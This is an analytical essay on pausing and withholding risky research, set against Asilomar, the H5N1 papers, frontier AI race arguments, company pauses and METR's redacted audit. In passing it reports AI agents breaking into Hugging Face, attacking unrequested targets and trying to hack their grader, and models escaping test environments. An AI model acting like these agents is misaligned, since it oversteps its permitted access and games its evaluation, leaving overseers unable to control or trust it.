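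The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, were mainly worried about accidents. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the fears proved exaggerated. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar offers little evidence about how to restrain people who mean harm.

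The 2011–12 dispute was about misuse. Teams under Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals waited, but nobody found a practical way to give the details only to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full by June. Meanwhile, flu researchers had announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

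Asilomar came closest to passing the proportionality test. The pause covered particular experiments, a meeting was due to review it, and safety precautions could replace it. Szilard's first attempt failed because a single team could defeat it, and the effort to withhold the flu papers began only after the work was finished. A pause on outdoor SAI tests could copy Asilomar's good features, but it would have to cover companies that do not depend on public grants or on other scientists' approval.

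### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot-Curie was not reckless, but he and Szilard disagreed about whether publishing was wise, and the one more willing to publish decided the outcome. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides whether the action happens, even if everyone means well.

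Suppose that publishing a certain aircraft design would do more harm than good, and that each engineer who could publish it has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If n engineers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That comes to 5% for one engineer, about 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. In reality the chance would grow more slowly, because engineers read the same studies and tend to make the same mistakes.

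Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give up some of their independence, for instance by accepting a majority vote. If ten engineers each have a 5% chance of being wrong and follow the majority, the chance of wrongly publishing falls to less than one in 100,000. The engineers would first have to know about one another, which is difficult when some of them work in secret. A vote corrects individual errors of judgement, but it wouldn't make the engineers a legitimate authority, because it would leave out the farmers whose rainfall was at stake.

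The curse can also stop good research when any one of several bodies can block it. Suppose a harmless balloon test needs the consent of a university, an advisory committee, a launch company and a local council, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing. The test then has a 59% chance of being blocked. SCoPEx was in a similar position, since the team, Harvard and the launch company could each have stopped the flight.

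One person's restraint does little to reduce the curse. If one of the ten engineers resolves never to publish, the chance that somebody will publish falls only from 40% to 37%. The real effect is probably even smaller, because careful engineers are the most likely to hold back and were already the least likely to publish by mistake. Szilard faced the same problem in 1939, when his silence was useless unless Joliot-Curie also kept quiet.

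## Slowing frontier AI research when rivals may not

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, are in much the same position as Szilard. Any one of them can hold back, but doing so may achieve little if the others carry on.

Critics who want frontier AI companies to slow down often argue from predicted misuse. They expect companies to rush out unsafe models, governments to use AI against rivals or their own citizens, and criminals to use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some of these critics come from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes his charge that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means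 AI far more capable than people.

The companies' usual defence is the AI race argument:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. Some of the likely builders are reckless or serve authoritarian governments.
3. The world will be safer if careful developers are at the frontier when it happens.
4. Careful developers cannot be at the frontier unless they do capability research, the work that makes models more powerful.
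5. So they should do that research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he supports the third step with a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and its reputation for responsible practices attracts staff, which gives rivals a reason to copy those practices. Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which requires someone else to stay ahead of them.

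### A lesser evil that pays

The race argument resembles the Arm the Future argument in taking other people's failure as given and presenting research as the best response, so some of Gardiner's objections apply to both. He complained that supporters of geoengineering research treat the chance of an emergency as if their research could not affect it. Amodei admits that Anthropic's work affects the AI race, since being ahead gives the company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives this speeding up more weight than Amodei does, arguing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, which does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He adds that a company could set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent.

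One difference is that frontier AI companies can make far more money from their research than climate modellers can. A climate modeller who helps later generations prepare for an emergency may get a grant. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, after claiming a potential market of $30 trillion.

The danger can also come from the AI system itself, because it can pursue goals, unlike sulfate particles. During a security test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Amodei, they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. This part of the case for slowing down resembles the worry that an experiment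 will go wrong, and it doesn't depend on predicting misuse, because such a system could do harm without anyone misusing it.

Research and use are also much harder to separate in AI than in geoengineering. Simulating stratospheric aerosol injection does not cool the planet, but a company can use a new AI model to help build the next one as soon as training ends, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Cicerone proposed allowing geoengineering research to proceed freely, with a moratorium on testing and deployment. That approach would be hard to apply to AI because using the model is part of the research. The nearest equivalent is a law Amodei wants that would, for an initial 60 to 90 days, bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

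Some invented figures show how these differences affect the race argument. Suppose that if a careful company left the field, a reckless rival would finish first, with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company stays, it has an even chance of finishing first, and its own chance of causing a catastrophe is only 10%. The overall risk then falls to 20%. But the extra competition may leave everybody less time for safety work. Staying in the race therefore reduces the risk only if

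q × (r − c) > s,

where q is the chance that the careful company finishes first, r and c are the risks if the reckless and the careful developer win, and s is the risk that the company adds by speeding up the race. With these figures, staying is worthwhile as long as s is below 10 percentage points. If nobody really knows how to control such systems, and even the careful company has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the limit drops to 2.5 points. The Race to the Top raises the limit again. If the company's example cut the reckless rival's risk from 30% to 25%, it would add 2.5 points, and the company would not have to finish first to set that example.

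The race argument is therefore strongest when care makes a large difference and competition adds little danger. Anthropic's leaders believe the first is true, but nobody has measured either effect.

### Predicting a race while taking part in it

Clark's consistency test rules out arguments in which people treat their own choices as fixed, as her fossil fuel executive did. AI companies risk failing this test. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With so few companies so close together, each creates much of the pressure that the others complain about. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for limits on superintelligence, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned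 AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically implied that Altman could do something about it himself.

This is only partly fair. If OpenAI stopped alone, others would probably do the work, much as a keener chemist would have taken George's job. But a company can still offer to stop if its rivals do, accept outside inspection, and lobby for laws that bind everyone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the competitive pressure that deters companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development. Their request passes Clark's test because they treat the race as something to change.

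Amodei partly passes this test. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, without waiting for its rivals. His position on a pause is less clear. On 30 November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Bradford Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. Anthropic does not control whether that condition is met, so it can legitimately plan around a forecast about it. Calling a pause among American companies infeasible would be harder to defend, because Anthropic's own refusal would help make it infeasible.

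The race argument also seems to rely on the assumption that commercial pressure will make rivals reckless but not the careful company. That could be true if the company had better leaders or stronger internal rules, but it needs evidence. Coxon, who had worked at two of these companies, thought neither was acting responsibly.

Advocates of a pause also have a consistency problem. If companies will risk everyone's lives for profit, it is hard to see why they would honour a pause, or why governments that have allowed the race would enforce one. Clark made the same complaint about academics who thought governments could not manage geoengineering but could transform the world's energy system.

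Advocates can answer that they rely on enforcement rather than goodwill. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, and some advocates argue that governments could control these as they already control nuclear material. Governments would also have a selfish reason to cooperate, because no country gains from a system that nobody can control. In this respect dangerous AI is more like mirror bacteria than like stratospheric aerosol injection, since a country might gain by cooling the planet at its neighbours' expense. This answer seems good for governments that believe in the danger, but a government that expects to keep control of its AI stands to gain a great deal by building it first.

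The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has a plan that allows for rivals refusing to slow down. Its researchers proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that they would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan is weakest at the start, when the United States would have to halt a hugely valuable industry before getting anything in return.

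Opponents also warn that a pause would create an overhang. Chips and ideas would accumulate, and when the pause ended, AI might advance in a sudden jump that was more dangerous than steady progress. This is a good objection to a short halt in training while other work continues, but a weaker one to the limits Lifland favours on the computing power companies may use for AI research, since those would also slow the accumulation of ideas. Some opponents fear that enforcing a long pause would make the world more authoritarian. That risk would be greater if inspectors had to watch every small cluster of chips rather than a few giant data centres.

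A pause is useful only if people can make good use of the time. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he says, can teach researchers a great deal about what can go wrong, and an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is perhaps the strongest argument for slowing down now, and Amodei makes it even though his company profits from developing AI quickly.

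### Commercial motives

Gardiner distrusted the case for geoengineering research because it is convenient for the people who hear it. The race argument, that AI companies shouldn't slow down if their rivals won't, is even more convenient for those companies because it implies they have a duty to do what makes them rich.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a version of this charge against Amodei. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for instance by making its rivals adopt testing that it already does. He doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators who earned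 a fifth of their colleagues' pay would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the one between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it.

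That is a strong objection to a voluntary scheme. It is weaker against Amodei's later position, since by November he wanted the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He also opposed letting a federal AI law weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause, or stop states from setting stricter safety rules in most areas. Someone who only wanted to protect his profits would be unlikely to take these positions, though strict rules can burden smaller competitors more than large ones.

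The companies' main answer is that they have made real sacrifices. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company delayed training its next model and was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to safety-related work. These steps look costly, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do Anthropic much harm, although one morning's trading is no evidence of Amodei's motives.

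Gardiner's idea of creative myopia is more useful here than guesses about sincerity. A company would be guilty of creative myopia if it cited the danger of authoritarian AI to justify its speed, but had ruled out a joint slowdown to avoid losing sales. Amodei's support for laws that would bind Anthropic is evidence against that charge. He chose a 14-day waiting period for Anthropic even though he thinks the law should begin with 60 to 90 days. That slightly supports the charge, although rivals would not have to wait at all.

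Motives matter most for claims that outsiders can't check. Outsiders can compare two models on a public test, but they can't observe whether the world would have been safer without Anthropic, so the company's confidence on that point deserves less weight.

### What one company's restraint achieved

OpenAI stopped first, announcing in August 2026 a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two worrying developments: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. In September Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought the companies might struggle to agree.

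OpenAI then unilaterally paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the safeguards it now uses, from training to release.

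OpenAI's eleven-day pause shows that a leading company can stop its most valuable work when it finds a specific fault. It is poor evidence about restraint based on predicted misuse, because OpenAI was responding to its own systems' behaviour and resumed once it had new safeguards. The pause was also too short to show whether rivals would overtake a company that stopped for longer. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that the pause hurt its competitive position and that a company holding back alone can fall behind.

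Anthropic's delay was longer but applied only to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, which it put off by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

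The AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives a much smaller figure for the effect on the world. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research and development continues, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to study waiting periods.

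| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| Waiting 60 days | 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) |

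The waiting periods do more because they apply to every new model, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These delays are all much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to a driver slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he ought to stop. After reading the sequel, Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

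All these estimates come from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Anthropic's delay did almost nothing to slow AI development worldwide, but the estimate of two to three days doesn't capture everything it achieved. If better security stops a reckless government from stealing the next model, it prevents one of the kinds of misuse that critics predict, regardless of its effect on when superintelligence arrives. Lifland also sees some value in practising a waiting period before anyone needs a long one.

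### How much time coordination could buy

A company that slows down alone can also lose its lead to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose the best of these were three months behind the leading companies' models. If every leading company made no progress for six weeks while open-model developers kept up their pace, the gap would shrink by almost half.

If the real gap is that short, supporters of the race argument can say that a careful company has very little time to spare. Critics can reply that staying ahead does not keep a dangerous ability from reckless people for long, since they may be able to download it a few months later. If the developers of open models learn from the leaders, the leaders' speed also affects how soon that happens. Even three months would help defenders, who could use the time to repair software flaws that the newest models can find.

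Coordination would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, but it may carry legal risks. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to offer customers less, and Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. If he is right, companies cannot simply arrange a slowdown among themselves, but they should still ask governments to impose one.

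OpenAI proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The company has not yet said exactly where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman also defend competition, partly because it helps to prevent a concentration of power. That concern applies to any slowdown that a few large companies design for themselves, since it could protect their position as well as the public.

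An agreement among American companies would not cover China. Amodei thinks the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, yet he hopes for an extra year or two. By these figures, American companies could probably not take that long without falling behind unless Chinese developers also slowed down. He wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which might lengthen the lead, and to seek an agreement with its government. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than any likely lead, and so gives an agreement with China much higher priority. They therefore disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe as well as about whether rivals can be trusted.

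## Withholding AI models and findings from those who might misuse them

Companies that keep building more capable AI can still limit who uses their models and what outsiders learn about them. They can withhold four things.

| What a developer can withhold | What sharing it involves | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Letting people use the model on the company's own computers | Yes, apart from the answers already given |
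| Weights | Letting people download the trained model | No |
| Methods | Publishing training code, data or ideas | No |
| Evidence | Publishing test results and other findings about capabilities or risks | No |

A company that gives people access to a model without releasing its weights can screen their requests and the model's answers, close the account of anyone who abuses the model, or withdraw it from everyone at once. Weights are a file, and once strangers have copies, they can run the model on their own machines, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests and pass it on, and the developer cannot stop them.

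### GPT-2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company published a technical paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model's weights, the data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the announcement, which said of the decision, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

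OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and let selected partners study the biggest ones early. It released the full model in November 2019. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing it added little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported at the November release that it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

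Critics thought the delay was futile. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI had expected others to replicate it, and had hoped only to limit how many could do so at first and to give people time to discuss the risks. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the delay helped, because the model could have been harmless, or it could have been dangerous and OpenAI handled it well.

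### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", after security researchers' usual practice of telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied, as security researchers often do, that attackers would find the method anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay in releasing GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later defended the full release of his own team's model by arguing that the dangers made openness necessary.

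Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know whether these arguments worked for AI. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. For attackers, the main factors are:

- whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another;
- whether they would notice and understand the publication;
- how much more money and expertise they would need to use it;
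- whether they could turn knowledge meant for defence into a better attack.

The case for withholding also depends on whether defenders already have the knowledge and can use it, how many more people would work on a defence after publication, whether an effective defence exists, and how much it would cost to put in place everywhere.

The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." Who they are depends on what the developer shares. A new idea helps experts who nearly had it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who could not afford to train a model.

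It is usually better to disclose a software flaw, because a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to every computer over the internet. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace all the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

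Automatic detection offers only limited help. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's output. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and that one article in a hundred was written by a machine. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 written by machines and 495 written by people, so about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written. Publishing a detector also lets attackers practise evading it.

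Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and public oversight, which might still outweigh the harm.

They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, arguing that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. But that question assumes everyone will comply. If one group is certain to publish, the others' restraint only delays publication, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders can do in that time.

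### What has changed since 2020

Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with publication. Companies now sell access to models without releasing the weights, so they can let millions of people use a model and still screen what it does. They can therefore withhold the weights and still provide most of the benefits.

Models have also become capable of hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. Defenders can patch software flaws, so giving them early access to a model is probably more useful than the fake voices and fake news of 2020 would suggest. But it only helps if they install the fixes before attackers get a similar model, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the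 leading models.

The third change matters most for methods and evidence. AI now does much of the work of improving AI, so a published method can speed up the whole field, including work on the next dangerous model. The "attacker" may be a rival company that means no harm but is less careful. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could also cover people who use research carelessly, though they developed it for deliberate misuse.

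### The paused releases

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous uses of a model. Anthropic had found that the classifiers fell short of the standard it thought more capable models required. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. These steps are separate from the six-week delay in training the next model.

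The pause is mostly not paternalistic, since a filter that blocks help with hacking a hospital protects the hospital, not the hacker. The charge of paternalism would be fair if the filters were mainly there to stop adults from getting medical advice that might hurt them. Outsiders can partly check the filters' purpose by looking at what they block.

Commercial secrecy is also a poor explanation, since a company earns nothing from customers who can't use its new model. Anthropic could have other business reasons, such as fear of a scandal or a shortage of computers to run the model. Its stated reason would be more credible if it published how often the filters fail and what failure rate would end the pause, and let independent testers confirm the results. That reason would be less credible if the company sold the same model to favoured customers without adequate safeguards, or if the pause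 ended as soon as a rival launched something better.

The pause is a fairly good restriction because it is easy to reverse, it targets a specific danger, and Amodei named the condition for ending it. Its weakness is that Anthropic decides for itself whether its filters are good enough.

### The METR redactions

The other case concerns evidence gathered by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about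 80% of the speed-up.

The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

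This is not paternalism either, because Anthropic was not trying to protect readers from their own mistakes. Protection of third parties is much harder to distinguish from commercial secrecy, because the same facts might help a careless rival build a dangerous model and help any rival take Anthropic's customers. Anthropic gives both reasons. In a letter to a committee of the British House of Commons, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

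Rivals could already learn the most encouraging fact, that AI can greatly speed up AI research, from the published conclusion. In Bostrom's terms, the redactions could reduce a data hazard but not that idea hazard. The redactions are easiest to defend if they cover working methods, such as how Anthropic organises its AI agents, and hardest if they cover measurements that would show how fast the company is moving without revealing how. Outsiders don't know how much of the missing evidence is of each kind.

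They can look at whom the company refuses. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, had asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic declined on 4 December, and the same day he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for not publishing the material, but said this did not rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence. A committee of MPs does not build AI, so a confidential copy would help rivals only if somebody leaked it. If Anthropic refused again, it would need to explain why it thought a leak was likely or would be very harmful.

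Outsiders can also compare what a company says in public with what it says in private. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above twofold plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

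The difference matters because the speed-up is relevant to a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about, though it was not false. This omission was not needed to protect the public from reckless rivals, since nobody could learn how to build a model from the words "possibly more than 2".

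None of this proves that the redactions were mainly commercial. Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to hide its progress. But Anthropic keeps using the methods that it says would be dangerous if others had them, so the redactions restrict its rivals but not itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Amodei wanted companies to share their findings publicly and thought regulation should start with transparency. That position is consistent with publishing findings about risk while withholding methods, but it is harder to reconcile with withholding most of the evidence for a finding.

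### Openness and its limits

The best argument for openness is that people cannot hold a company to account for what they cannot see. Secrecy also leaves room for rumour. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes claims among industry insiders in late November that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the claims and some experts thought them overblown, but people outside the company had no good way to check. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research gives outsiders some view of the projects inside laboratories. This argument supports publishing evidence much more than releasing weights, since a regulator can learn how dangerous a model is without everybody being able to download it.

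Defence is a reason to share access to AI models. A hospital's security team needs to find the hospital's weak points before an attacker does, but it can usually do so using a model through an account that the developer can close. Some defenders need a model's weights, for instance to study how it works internally or to run it on data they can't send to another company.

Supporters of openness also fear concentrated power. When a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it, the company has an ability nobody else has, and governments may depend on it for advice about the technology they are trying to regulate. Releasing the weights would spread that ability more widely than anything else. But criminals and hostile governments would get the weights too, and the organisations with the most computers could still do the most with the model. Laws that limit what a company may do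 with its unreleased models would address the problem more directly.

The case against openness is therefore strongest for the weights of models that could help many people do serious harm, where defences are poor and nobody can reverse the release. It is also fairly strong for methods that would speed up every developer. It is weakest for evidence about risk, which the public needs to judge whether the other restrictions are justified.

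### Vetted users, auditors and delays

One compromise is to give full access only to people the developer has checked, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 partners. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of whom mean harm, and the checks turn away nine of those ten but also one in ten of the honest applicants. The developer then admits 891 honest users and one malicious one, and wrongly refuses 99 people. Vetting works much better when the developer hosts the model than when it hands over the weights, because it can watch for the malicious user and close the account. A malicious user who has the weights can post them online for everybody, and the checks will have achieved very little. Vetting also gives the developer power over who benefits, so refused applicants should be able to appeal to somebody outside the company.

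Another compromise is to let outside auditors see what the public can't. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, for example, come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether one of Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, then published its own assessment and a description of the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Auditors can therefore sometimes publish their main evidence without the heavy redactions of the October assessment.

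Audits have limits too. When METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) did not examine whether the company was right to leave out the non-public evidence the report relied on. METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on the company for access. Auditors would be in a stronger position if the law guaranteed them access and a regulator, not the company, settled disputes about redactions.

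METR has also proposed sharing sensitive findings in tiers, with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR acknowledges that disclosure rules might tempt developers not to look for risks. Requiring developers to test for risks as well as disclose them would reduce that temptation.

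Delaying publication is often the simplest compromise. The commercial and safety reasons for secrecy will both weaken as other developers work out the details that could help a rival today. Anthropic could promise to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless an independent reviewer found that a particular item was still dangerous. The company would lose little by doing this if its stated reasons for secrecy are the real ones. Legislators who are deciding now whether to limit the use of AI to build better AI could not wait that long, so they would still need to see the evidence in confidence.
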